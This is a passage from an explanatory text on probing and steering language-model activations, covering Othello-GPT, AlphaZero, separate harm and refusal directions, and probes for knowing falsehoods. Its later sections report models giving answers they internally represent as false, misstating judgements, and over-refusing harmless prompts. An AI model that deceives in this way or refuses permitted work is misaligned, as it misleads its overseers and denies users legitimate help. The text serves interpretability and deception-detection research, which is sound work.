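| −1 | −1 | Black | −α − β + γ |
| +1 | −1 | White | α − β + γ |
| −1 | +1 | White | −α + β + γ |

The average score for the two black cases is γ, so γ has to be positive. But the average for the two white cases is also γ, so γ has to be negative, and no choice of weights can satisfy both.

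This also explains why the failed probes scored about 75%. On average over a game, roughly half the squares are empty. A probe that identified all the empty squares and guessed the colour of every disc would be right on all the empty squares and on half of the discs.

A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. One hidden unit could be active only when m and t are both +1, and another only when both are −1. Adding the two gives 1 for a black disc and 0 for a white one. Nanda suspects that the original nonlinear probe learned something like this. If so, the probe was calculating the colour from two simpler facts in the activations. According to Nanda, the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the probe was computing on top of a linear representation, while Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear representation.

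In hindsight, the network's labels are more convenient than ours. If every disc on the board changes colour, Black's legal moves become White's, so a network that represents discs as "mine" and "yours" needs only one set of rules for both players. Nanda and colleagues take this as a general warning against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network.

### What editing the board established

To check that the network uses this representation, Nanda and colleagues changed the activations in 1,000 unfinished games. They flipped a disc by pushing the activations at each layer along the "mine" or "yours" direction. If the altered board had N legal moves, they took the network's top N predictions and counted the legal moves missed and the illegal moves included. The edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction reduced it from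 2.73 to 0.02.

The edits show that the network relies on a representation of the board, but not whether that representation uses "mine" or "black". An edit doesn't change whose turn it is, so changing a disc from "yours" to "mine" also changes its colour. Edits based on the nonlinear black/white probe worked nearly as well, leaving 0.12 errors. The evidence for "mine" is that a linear probe can read it, and that some of the network's components take information only from the current player's earlier moves, or only from the opponent's.

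Othello-GPT's concept differs only mildly from ours, because "black/white" and "mine/yours" labels describe the same board, and anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between them. A language model that tracked violent wording instead of harm would classify some texts differently than we do, and no translation would remove the difference.

Even the relabelled probes get worse towards the end of a game. From about move 30, the network increasingly computes the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the one where the probes recover the full board. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network doesn't need a perfect board once few squares are empty, because a simpler rule may be enough. Alternatively, it may have learned a simpler rule because it computes late boards badly. It still uses the board, since edits to late positions cut the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11.

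### Later Othello studies

*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found linear board representations in Othello networks of several depths. *MetaOthello* (2026) extended the mine/yours result to networks trained on variants of the rules, but the probes performed worse on networks that had learned more than one variant.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, avoided probes because they can pick up spurious correlations. They trained seven language models on Othello and looked for a mapping to align one model's activations with another's. One version of their method used no matching pairs of positions. For models trained on random games, it produced average cosine similarities between 0.73 and 0.97.

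Yuan and Søgaard consider this stronger evidence than the earlier probes that language models learn the board. It suggests that different models learn similar things from the game, but the mapping doesn't identify the features they share, so it doesn't show whether the models use "mine" or "black". The models compared had also trained on only 20,000 games. After that much training on random games, 27% to 38% of their top predictions were illegal, so they are unlikely to have shared an accurate board. Some of the similarity probably comes from something else, such as how far the game has progressed.

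*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) tested whether Othello networks rely on the board position when they learn new tasks. It trained the networks further on small sets of games with randomly generated outputs, then examined how they generalised. A network that organised games by board position should treat two games alike if they lead to the same position. The Othello networks showed little sign of doing this, even though nearly all their moves were legal. A probe can therefore find a representation that a network uses for one task but not for others.

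### AlphaZero and the capturable queen

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) found a possible rival concept in chess by studying a probe's worst errors. Their paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, examined a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. AlphaZero's network estimates who is winning and suggests moves, and a search procedure uses both to explore how the game might continue.

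McGrath and colleagues trained linear probes to predict human chess concepts from the network's activations. One concept was the overall score that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, gives a position by combining terms such as the value of each side's pieces, king safety and how freely the pieces can move. By the tenth layer of the trained network, the probe explained over 75% of the variation in this score.

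They then calculated the probe's error, or residual, for each test position:

ε = (c − ĉ)²

The outliers were the positions above the 99.95th percentile for the difference between the probe's prediction and Stockfish's score, which would be about 15 out of 30,000. In 12 of these, the probe's prediction was more favourable to White than Stockfish's score, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen.

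Stockfish and AlphaZero look ahead in different ways. Suppose Black has just captured White's queen, leaving White a queen behind, but White can capture Black's in return. Stockfish's scoring function doesn't need to account for the recapture, because Stockfish's search goes deeper during an exchange and will find it. AlphaZero's search can stop halfway through an exchange, so its network has to account for the recapture. A probe reading that network may then give White a better score than Stockfish's function does. McGrath and colleagues call this a "difference of opinion".

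The outliers also lay close together in the network's activation space. Many other clusters of positions with extreme scores contained no outliers, so an extreme score alone doesn't explain the grouping.

McGrath and colleagues warn that this example is probably exceptional and that many large errors will be failures of the regression. The activations may lack the relevant information, or the probe may be unable to use it. Their probes, for example, had a penalty that pushed most weights to zero. If the network records a threat to a queen at the square where the queen stands, such a probe might learn to detect the threat only on the squares where queens are most often in danger.

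The queen pattern could also come from the probe, which learned to predict Stockfish's score, so its output isn't AlphaZero's own assessment. The network might represent the current piece count and the coming capture separately, while the probe combines them. We could compare the probe's prediction with the network's estimate of who is winning in those 12 positions. If that estimate also allows for the capture, the network does assess the positions differently from Stockfish's function.

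A probe can also do badly because its target combines several things. McGrath and colleagues found that Stockfish's overall score for threats was much harder to predict than narrower facts, such as whether a player could capture the opponent's queen. The network seems to detect threats but may weigh them differently from Stockfish, although the probes may also have missed some information. "Harmful" similarly combines what could happen with how bad it would be. If a harm probe fails, a team could probe separately for weapons, deception and self-injury before concluding that the model has no concept of harm.

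### Turning the two cases into tests

The Othello researchers tested a rival definition by relabelling. A team could do the same in four steps:

1. Define the rival precisely enough to label every example without looking at the probe's scores.
2. Relabel the examples and train a new probe of the same design, using the same layer and number of examples.
3. Compare the two probes on held-out examples, allowing for how well the input alone predicts each set of labels.
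4. Check the result against something other than a probe, such as the network's behaviour.

The third step matters because some labels are easier to predict than others. A probe for "contains the word 'kill'" would probably score high on almost any language model, regardless of how the model decides what to refuse. The Othello comparison was unusually fair because both definitions mark the same squares as empty and divide the discs into two groups.

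If nobody has a rival definition yet, the team can look for one in the residuals, as McGrath and colleagues did:

1. Calculate how far the probe's score is from the label for each held-out example.
2. Select the largest errors using a cutoff chosen in advance, and separate the scores that are too high from those that are too low.
3. Look for a feature that the errors in one direction share, and write it down as a rule.
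4. Count how often that feature occurs among examples the probe scored well.
5. Use the rule to predict the errors on new examples.

A harm probe might score too high mostly on prompts with violent words, and too low mostly on polite requests for help with fraud.

The last two steps guard against a rule that fits by luck. If White could take Black's queen in half of all chess positions, the chance of this being true in each of 12 unrelated positions would be 1 in 4,096. But someone who checked 1,000 independent, equally common features would have about a 22% chance of finding at least one that all 12 positions shared. A rarer feature is much better evidence. If it occurs in a tenth of positions, the chance of finding it in all 12 is one in a trillion, and checking 1,000 such features raises the chance of a lucky match only to about one in a billion.

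People can also keep adjusting a rule until it fits the errors they have seen, so the working criterion for concept divergence requires them to settle on the rule before looking at new cases. McGrath and colleagues guarded against this in part by using the first concept, layer and training stage they tried and by not tuning the cutoff. But they noticed the queen pattern by reading the outliers, so a new set of positions would test it better. The Othello relabelling has passed a test of this kind. The idea came from a single neuron, and probes using the new labels then worked on held-out games and on other networks.

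A rule that predicts new errors may still describe only the probe. That would have been the case for Klein's probes, whose errors came largely from associations in their training data. The team still has to retrain the probe on decorrelated examples and check whether the model's behaviour follows the same rule.

### Teaching a network's concepts to grandmasters

Relabelling requires a definition, but a network may have concepts that people can't yet define. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for such concepts. They started with positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. For each position, they took the continuation AlphaZero chose and weaker ones from its search, then looked for a direction in activation space that scored the chosen continuation higher at every step.

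They kept only the directions that passed two tests. In the first, they trained an earlier version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrated a direction, then checked whether it matched the stronger version's moves more often on other positions of the same kind. This removed 97.6% of the directions. In the second, the direction had to be easier to reconstruct from activations in AlphaZero's games than from activations in human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining directions.

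Four chess grandmasters then solved puzzles based on several of the concepts, studied AlphaZero's calculations for those puzzles, and solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying AlphaZero's calculations | Correct on new puzzles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 42% |
| 2 | 33% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 42% |
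| 4 | 38% | 44% |

All four players improved, but the sample was small. The percentages fit 12 puzzles per test for the first three players and 16 for the fourth, which would mean that together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before and 24 of 52 afterwards. There was no comparison group, so some of the improvement could have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final test. Schut and colleagues did include a comparison when they taught networks, and those taught with positions that illustrated a concept improved more on it than those taught with random positions from AlphaZero's games.

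The grandmasters often found novel elements in AlphaZero's ideas, describing moves as "something new" and even "not natural". One concept combined improving a player's own pieces with restricting the opponent's. The player who studied it solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward. Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in which concepts it treats as relevant to a position. It seems to give less weight to the value of the pieces and more to space and activity. A concept that looks new may therefore be a different weighting of familiar ones.

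A similar study could help with harmfulness. A team could show reviewers prompts with the model's verdicts, then ask them to predict its verdicts on new prompts. If these reviewers did better than others who had seen only the human labels, they would have learned something about what the model tracks, even if they couldn't put it into words.

### Exact rules and a checkable state

These methods are easier to use on board games, which have exact rules and a state that anyone can check. A short program can work out the colour of every Othello disc, and whose turn it is, from the list of moves. Nanda and colleagues could therefore label the squares in 3.5 million training games without annotators and rule out wrong labels as the reason the first probes failed. They could also use the rules to list exactly which moves were legal after each edit.

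In chess, the rules determine whether White can take a queen, but Stockfish's score for a position involves judgement. McGrath and colleagues point out that another engine, another version of Stockfish or a grandmaster might assess the same position differently.

No program can calculate harm from rules, so people have to label both "harmful" and rivals such as "sounds violent". A relabelled probe might therefore do better only because the second set of labels was more consistent. Nanda also cautions against generalising from Othello to language models. Othello-GPT needs the board for its only task and seems to use about 128 of its 512 dimensions to represent it, whereas a language model might do well enough with simpler shortcuts.

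"The model is about to refuse" is a good first choice when relabelling a harm probe, because it is one of the few alternatives to harm that a team can label without deciding what harm is. The team can run the model on each prompt and record whether it refuses, although someone still has to decide how to count partial refusals.

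## Experiments that change the model's activations

If a team relabels its prompts by whether the model refuses them, the new probe may score higher than the old one, but neither score shows what the model does with the information. To find out, the team has to change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. This tests Harding's use criterion and can also help identify the concept in use. Suppose the team strengthens the state that a probe reads, then asks the model for a cake recipe. If the model calls the recipe dangerous, the state probably has something to do with harm. If the model only declines to share the recipe, the state may just be a decision to refuse.

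### Adding and removing a direction

Steering adds a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and token, v is the direction of the push and α is its strength. A common choice for v is μ₁ − μ₀, where μ₁ is the average activation for examples with the concept and μ₀ is the average for examples without it.

Erasure removes a direction. If w has length 1, the formula is

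h′ = h − (w · h)w

Afterwards w · h′ is 0 for every input, so a probe along w gives every prompt the same score. A new probe could often still find the property along another direction, so Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) repeated the step in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a probe, erased what it had found, trained another on the resulting activations, and continued until no linear probe did noticeably better than always guessing the most common label. Then they measured how much worse BERT had become at predicting words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

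| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word accuracy before | After erasure | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 types) | 92.3% | 264 | 94.1% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 94.0% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.0% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 94.1% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

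The probe found the starts of phrases far more often than the 59% expected from guessing, yet BERT predicted words just as well without that information. Across the six properties in the study, a probe's accuracy was almost uncorrelated with how much erasing the property hurt BERT's predictions. Belinkov contrasts this with an earlier experiment in which adjusting activations with a probe made a language model better at matching verbs to their subjects, so some probes find information that a model uses.

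The random control matters most in the last row, where erasing grammatical relations ruined BERT's predictions, but so did removing 738 random directions, which leaves very little of the activations intact. The result for parts of speech is much more convincing because accuracy recovered to 97.3% when Elazar and colleagues gave the labels back to the model and retrained its final step. This suggests that the missing labels could account for the damage.

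The null result for phrases comes only from tests in which BERT's input included the words it was predicting. When Elazar and colleagues hid those words, as in BERT's training, erasing information about where phrases start lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7% to 56.9%. They also suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers and no longer need them by the time it predicts a word.

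### Separate directions for harm and refusal

A chat model's prompt contains the user's instruction and then a few template tokens that mark the end of the user's turn. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) noticed that models refused harmful requests much less often without those template tokens. This suggested that the decision to refuse forms partly after the model has processed the whole request, so they compared activations at the last token of the instruction with activations at the last token of the full prompt.

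Models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so Zhao and colleagues examined the exceptions: harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the end of the instruction, the activations for these exceptions tended to resemble those for other requests in the same category, harmful or harmless. At the end of the full prompt, they tended to resemble those for other requests with the same outcome, refused or answered.

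The harmfulness direction is the difference in average activations between harmful and harmless instructions at the earlier position. The refusal direction separates refused from accepted prompts at the later position. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

Adding either direction made models refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions. Zhao and colleagues therefore asked the model whether a request could cause harm, with "Certainly" for yes and "No" for no. A model that judged the request harmful would answer "Certainly", while a typical refusal would be "No".

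| Request | Change to the activations | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | None | No |
| Make a cake | Add the harmfulness direction | Certainly |
| Make a cake | Add the refusal direction | No |
| Make a bomb | None | Certainly |
| Make a bomb | Subtract the harmfulness direction | No |
| Make a bomb | Add the refusal direction | No |

The evidence for the harmfulness direction is good, because a change in the model's judgement of harm explains both why it refused harmless requests and why it answered "Certainly" for the cake. A push towards refusal words would explain the refusals, but it should have produced "No" for the cake. A push towards agreement would explain "Certainly" but not the refusals.

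The refusal direction is harder to interpret. Zhao and colleagues infer from the unchanged "No" for the cake that the model still judged it harmless. But the refusal direction also changed the answer for the bomb to "No", probably by making that word more likely rather than by making the model judge bombs harmless. In the forum discussion of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, a commenter objects that answering "No" isn't the same as declining to answer. One of the researchers replies that the direction may work in a shallow way, by eliciting words that models learned to use in refusals. A team could check this by swapping the answers, so that "No" means harmful. If the refusal direction produced "No" for the cake in both versions, we couldn't infer the model's judgement from its answers.

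### Testing a disputed harm probe

A team can use the same method to test whether its harm probe detects that a prompt is harmful or that the model would refuse it. The team first checks whether the probe flags harmless prompts that the model refuses. It then steers the model along the direction that separates the probe's high-scoring prompts from its low-scoring ones, and asks the model whether a prompt is harmful.

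If the probe flags the refused prompts, and steering produces refusals but never the answer "Certainly", the probe most likely detects refusal. If the probe doesn't flag those prompts and steering does produce "Certainly", it probably detects harm, and the model's concept agrees with ours on those prompts. If the probe flags them and steering also produces "Certainly", the model may really be classifying harmless requests as harmful.

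Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that many excessive refusals are not of that last kind, because activations at the end of the instruction tended to be similar for refused harmless prompts and other harmless prompts. Llama 2's refusals of XSTest's video-game prompts fit this pattern, since it mostly recognised those prompts as safe.

The choice of layer can make the test misleading. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found separate harmfulness and refusal directions in five families of models. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly at right angles by layer 27. A probe at layer 12 would have trouble telling harm from refusal even if the model separated them in later layers.

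A probe trained on many kinds of harm may also learn to detect refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction varied between categories of risk, while the refusal direction was more consistent. If the training prompts range from weapons to fraud, refusal may be the easiest single signal for the probe to learn.

### A whistle-blower's motives

Harm is a judgement, while refusal is an action. In *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue*, Wu and Shi (2026) looked for a similar gap between what a model represents and the judgement it reports. In their story, Dr Bauer learns that a colleague is billing an insurer for treatments that never happened. He either keeps quiet or reports it to the clinic's compliance office, the authorities or a newspaper. Readers rate, from 1 to 6, how far he acted from duty, concern for others, self-interest or a wish to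 harm.

Wu and Shi compared ratings from two groups of 125 and 742 people with those from Gemma 4 12B, an open model from Google. When Dr Bauer reported the fraud, the model rated his concern for others 0.87 to 1.16 points higher than people did and his self-interest 0.87 to 1.24 points lower. It also rated the wish to harm lower. It rated duty higher than people did when he went to the authorities or the press, but not when he went to the compliance office. Four Claude models showed a broadly similar pattern.

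We can't tell from a model's ratings whether it fails to represent malice or represents it but leaves it out of the answer. To find out, Wu and Shi trained a probe for each motive on short texts about 70 everyday events. Each event appeared with all four motives, so the probes couldn't learn to associate a motive with a type of event. They applied the probes at the token where Gemma was about to give its rating, and put the probe's reading and the rating on a common scale, where 1 is the average for texts that state the motive and 0 is the average for texts that state its opposite.

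| Motive | Compliance office: probe | Compliance office: rating | Authorities: probe | Authorities: rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | 0.69 | 1.18 | 0.66 | 1.26 |
| Concern for others | 0.05 | 0.79 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Self-interest | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
| Wish to harm | 0.10 | −0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |

For self-interest and the wish to harm, the gaps between the probe's readings and Gemma's ratings are small and could easily be due to chance. Gemma seems to rate these motives low because its internal signal for them is weak. For duty and concern for others, the ratings are far above the probe's readings, so Gemma seems to add the extra virtue when it reports its judgement.

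A low reading could also come from a bad probe, so Wu and Shi added sentences to the story. The probe's reading rose to between 0.90 and 1.01 when a sentence stated that Dr Bauer wanted to harm his colleague. A sentence that only gave him a grudge raised the reading by 0.24 and the rating by 0.20. In a separate test, people and Gemma explained in their own words why an employee had reported his colleagues or kept quiet. A wish to harm or embarrass the colleagues came up in 8.5% to 16.3% of people's answers and at most 1% of Gemma's. Adding a grudge raised Gemma's share to between 55% and 93%. Gemma can therefore recognise malice and seems to share the concept with people, but with a different threshold, since it needs more reason than they do to infer malice.

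### Steering the ratings

Wu and Shi then steered Gemma at layer 33 of 48, adding α times the difference between the average activations for a motive and for its opposite. They steered towards the two bad motives and away from the two good ones. Each motive's rating reached the human average, at α = 0.27 for concern for others, 0.88 for the wish to harm, 0.90 for duty and 0.92 for self-interest. Most ratings moved smoothly, but duty barely changed until α reached 0.8, then dropped from slightly above the human level to 0.80 points below it at α = 1. This is consistent with the duty ratings depending on something besides the probed signal, though it doesn't show what.

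The pushes also changed the ratings for other motives. Strengthening the wish to harm raised the rating for self-interest almost to the human level, but also the rating for concern for others, which was already too high. Weakening either good motive lowered the ratings for both bad ones. The increase in concern for others doesn't fit Wu and Shi's description of the effect as one of valence (good or bad motives in general), because a general push towards bad motives shouldn't raise it.

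Some of the effect may come from the rating numbers rather than the motive. Wu and Shi took their averages at the token where the model was about to rate the motive. Texts that stated a motive usually led to a high number, and texts that stated its opposite usually led to a low one. The direction could therefore represent that the model is about to give a high number as well as the motive, just as a harm direction can also represent that the model is about to refuse. In an earlier test, however, moderate pushes towards the wish to harm affected the ratings for that motive specifically, which is evidence against the simplest version of this explanation.

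The probe results also make behaviour a less reliable guide to M. If a team had used Gemma's ratings to infer how much concern for others it represents, it would have overestimated this badly. (The opposite error is possible too, since a probe reads only one direction and the model may represent concern for others in some other form.)

### Directions that predict and directions that steer

Wu and Shi's probe for the wish to harm had classified the texts well, and they also tried steering with its weights. Moving the activations along that direction by up to five times the distance between the two groups of texts hardly changed the ratings, and moving them much further stopped the model from answering with a number.

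Suppose, for example, that an activation consists of two numbers, m + n and n, where m is +1 for harmful prompts and −1 for harmless ones, and n is noise. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, which leaves exactly m. But harmful and harmless prompts differ, on average, only in the first number. If later layers respond only to the first number, the most efficient push changes only that number. A push of the same length along the probe's direction, (1, −1), is only 71% as effective, because some of it goes into lowering the second number. If later layers instead subtract the noise as the probe does, the probe's direction is the better one to push. We can't tell from the probe's accuracy which of these is true.

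Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, measured the difference in three models, using a range of directions:

w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

Σ measures how activations vary among examples with the same label, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is small, the direction corrects for that variation, like the probe in the example. As λ grows, the direction approaches the plain difference of averages. To compare directions fairly, Sadeghi and Becker chose strengths that changed each model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount.

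The best directions for prediction had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on truthfulness and sentiment, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference of averages. For truthfulness, though, the best predictor shifted the models' answers only 21% to 64% as far as the difference of averages did. When the comparison was repeated at ten depths in each model, directions closer to the difference of averages steered better in 59 of 60 cases.

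The size of the gap depended on the concept. For sentiment, the best predictor steered about as well as the difference of averages. A direction between the two did better than either, but that advantage shrank or disappeared when Sadeghi and Becker used the same texts for both tasks. They calculated their directions from a formula, so the exact figures may not apply to probes trained by logistic regression.

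A failed attempt to steer with a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that a model ignores the concept. The team should at least also try the difference of averages, though even that may not be enough. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a steering direction for a probe that predicts whether a model's answer will be correct. These included the probe's weights and the difference of averages, and none consistently changed how often the model succeeded. The tests were small, and there may have been no direction to find, because a state that signals a likely mistake doesn't necessarily contain what the model needs to correct it.

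### When a successful push misleads

A strong push can change behaviour simply by moving the activations outside their usual range. When Wu and Shi pushed Gemma's activations in random directions, by the same distance that had changed its ratings of the wish to harm, the model almost entirely stopped giving numbers. That damage is easy to notice, but subtler damage can look like a real effect. Sadeghi and Becker steered models towards "I don't know" on factual questions. Where the models had given wrong answers that they seldom repeated when asked again, this increased abstentions by 18 to 44 percentage points. Random directions with the same side effect on neutral text increased them by 1 to 9 points, and stronger random pushes increased them further. Almost any push can change an unstable answer. Disputed prompts are often borderline, so a team that steers on them needs random directions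 for comparison.

A direction can also pass that test and still play no part in the model's normal processing. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) show this in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* with a network that copies its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The first unit has no connection to the output, and the second has one but is always 0, so the output comes entirely from the third.

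Suppose we run the network on 1, so that the hidden units hold (1, 0, 1). We then take the direction that combines the first two units equally and replace its value with the one it has when the input is 3. The first unit differs by 2 between the two inputs and the second stays the same, but the edit spreads the change equally over both. The hidden units become (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. The network behaves as if we had changed its input to 3, although we never touched the third unit, which carries the input to the output. The edit changed the output by opening a dormant pathway through the second unit. Erasure can mislead in the same way, since removing this direction changes the output from 1 to 0.

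Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small. They used unfinished sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John gives some milk to someone, which the model should complete with "Mary". They copied activations between versions of a sentence that named the two people in opposite orders. Copying all the activations in one layer slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name. Copying only a single direction in that layer, which they had found by searching for a large effect, weakened the preference by 46.7%. Most of this reduction depended on a part of the direction that had no connection to the output. Without that part, the reduction was 13.5%.

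One useful check is to compare the direction's effect with the whole layer's, since it would be very odd for one direction to matter that much when the whole layer doesn't. Another is to remove the disconnected part of the direction. This removal barely affected a direction that Makelov and colleagues found in the model's main stream of activations, which passes from layer to layer. They conclude only that a change in behaviour isn't enough to show that the model normally relies on the direction, not that such edits are useless.

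### Separating the five explanations

Interventions are most useful for distinguishing a probe that misreads the model from a model whose concept differs from the labels. Suppose the probe flags the Python prompt and the model refuses it. The team then subtracts a harmfulness direction, already tested on undisputed requests, from the model's activations. If the model had called the prompt harmful but now calls it harmless and answers it, the prompt was probably activating the same state as real threats, and the probe read the model correctly. If the model had called the prompt harmless all along and answers only when the team subtracts the refusal direction, the probe was probably detecting refusal instead of harm. If neither subtraction has any effect, the refusal may have another cause, or the team may have chosen the wrong layer.

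These experiments can't easily distinguish a different concept from a missing fact. A model that tracks violent wording and a model that hasn't learned what a process is could both treat the Python prompt as harmful, and subtracting the direction would have the same effect on both. To tell them apart, the team has to explain in the prompt what killing a process does.

Editing the activations also changes some rival concepts together. The Othello edits worked but couldn't separate "mine" from "black", because changing one changed the other. If a model's directions for harm and violent wording overlap, pushing the activations along one will also move them along the other, and the team will need prompts on which the two have different effects.

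No intervention can show that a label is wrong. Wu and Shi could steer Gemma's ratings to the human average, but closer agreement with people doesn't make the ratings more accurate, because Dr Bauer is fictional and nobody knows his motives.

A team can test whether the model has a stable concept by pushing its activations along the probe's direction in different settings. In Lampinen and colleagues' "opposite day" conversations, a probe's readings of true and false statements reversed. If pushing along that probe's direction made a model more truthful in an ordinary conversation and less truthful on opposite day, the direction would represent something closer to the expected answer than to the truth. The model might still have a stable concept of truth along another direction, so the team would need to repeat the test with a probe trained on both kinds of conversation.

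## Comparisons with the model's own judgements and with human categories

Zhao and colleagues steered a model and asked it whether making a cake could cause harm, and its answers helped them work out what a direction represents. A team can also ask the unedited model whether each prompt in its test set could cause harm, and use the answers as labels instead of human labels.

### The model's answers as labels

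We call the model's answer an elicited judgement, E. A single answer can depend on wording, so the team should ask several times in different words, and sometimes reverse the question so that "yes" means harmless. The team then has three verdicts on each prompt: the human label Y, the elicited judgement E and the probe's verdict S. Each verdict has two possible values, so if the three don't all match, exactly one differs from the other two. The table shows the possibilities for a prompt that people call harmless.

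| Model's answer | Probe | Likely source of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | The model has a different concept or lacks a fact, or the human label is wrong |
| Harmless | Harmful | The probe misreads the model |
| Harmful | Harmless | The model's answer doesn't match what it represents, or the probe has learned to imitate people |

If the probe and the model's answers both differ from the human labels on the same prompts, that is evidence that the model's concept differs from ours, because we wouldn't particularly expect a faulty probe to make the same mistakes as the model. The team still has to rule out that the model lacks a relevant fact or that the human labels are wrong. If the probe disagrees with both the model's answers and the human labels, the team should suspect the probe and check whether it has been detecting refusal. Sometimes the probe agrees with the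 human labels and the model's answer differs, as when Gemma's answer attributed more virtue to Dr Bauer than the model's activations seemed to represent.

Training a second probe on E makes the comparison more informative. Unlike a probe trained on human labels, this one is not rewarded in training for matching human judgements, although it is rewarded for departing from the tracked variable M wherever the model's answers do. The team should take the activations from the bare prompt, before asking the question, because otherwise the probe may only detect the answer the model is about to give.

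Comparing the two probes is most useful on prompts where Y and E are opposites. On these prompts, as in Jayabahu's rival trials, any probe's AUROC for Y and its AUROC for E add up to 1. If the probe trained on human labels scores 0.2 for those labels, it scores 0.8 for the model's answers, even though it wasn't trained on them. The signal it found is then probably closer to the model's judgement than to ours. If it instead scores 0.95 for the human labels, the activations contain the human distinction even where the model's answers depart from it.

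### Answers given under pressure

Elicited judgements make good labels only if the model has no particular reason to answer falsely. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, therefore asked a model for its view in a neutral setting before putting it under pressure. They had trained probes to detect knowing falsehoods, statements that a model makes but believes to be false. In most training conversations, the falsehood contradicted something earlier in the text. They then tested the probes on falsehoods that nobody could identify from the text alone.

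In one test, they asked each model every multiple-choice question ten times and kept the questions for which it always chose the same letter. They treated that letter as the model's belief, then added a hint that pushed the model towards a different one. They sampled up to 16 replies per question to collect some that kept the original answer and some that abandoned it, and discarded any that mentioned the answer key behind the hint. This left between 197 and 601 questions per model.

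These labels don't depend on the textbook answer. If a model believes a wrong answer and switches to the right one under pressure, the right answer counts as a falsehood. A probe that matches the labels must therefore track something other than textbook truth.

To score a reply, Hollinsworth and colleagues added a question such as "Would you have given the same answer without the answer key?", filled in "Yes" and then "No" as the model's answer, and compared the probe's scores. Their best probes, which combine information from many tokens and layers, consistently beat those that use a single token. One of them had a near-perfect AUROC on Qwen3.5 models with 9 billion parameters or more, but so did a much simpler measure, the model's own preference between admitting and denying that the key had made a difference. The probe clearly beat that measure only on the smallest Qwen3.5 model and two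 Nemotron-3 models.

These results don't quite show that the probe detects disbelief. A model that sees an answer key might change its belief, in which case its new answer would be sincere. Since the added question is about the key, the probe could succeed by detecting that the key changed the answer, whatever the model now believes.

In another test, models developed in China answered 90 open-ended questions on politically sensitive topics, sometimes truthfully and sometimes by repeating the government's position. Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how likely each answer was to contain a falsehood on a 100-point scale. Hollinsworth and colleagues counted answers above 90 as deceptive and those below 10 as honest, and dropped the rest. All four kinds of probe had an AUROC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest.

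Here the probe's verdict matches the outside judge's, and the model's answer differs from both. A model that had absorbed the official account would believe its answers, so a probe for statements a model knows are false shouldn't flag them. The high scores are evidence that these models represent such answers as false. However, dropping the ambiguous answers made the task easier, and official phrasing may have helped the probes. A text-only baseline, like the ones Garg calculated, would measure how much the phrasing helped.

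### When a gap between probe and answer is not a lie

When a truth probe is right and the model's answer is wrong, the model is not necessarily lying. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) examined such disagreements in two early models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J. They compared linear probes with the models' direct answers on yes/no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ) and true or false claims (CREAK). They also tried a weighted average of the two, which they used only where it improved on the probe in validation.

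| Questions | GPT2-XL: answers | GPT2-XL: probe | GPT-J: answers | GPT-J: probe | GPT-J: average of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8% | 62.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| SciQ | 76.1% | 78.8% | 84.1% | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| CREAK | 51.1% | 63.5% | 50.4% | 71.0% | 71.3% |

The probes were always more accurate, but Liu and colleagues wanted to know what kinds of disagreement lay behind the difference. They sorted cases by how confident each method was:

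- **Confabulation:** the model gives a confident wrong answer while the probe is unsure.
- **"Deception":** the model is confidently wrong and the probe is confidently right. The quotation marks are theirs, because this pattern is necessary for a lie but doesn't establish one.
- **Heterogeneity:** the probe does better on some questions and the model's answers do better on others.

Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK produced many cases of "deception", and it also produced many probe errors. Much of the probes' lead came from better calibration, meaning that when a probe gave answers a 70% chance of being right, about 70% of them were right. The probes gained mainly by handling uncertain questions better, rather than by being confidently right where the models were wrong.

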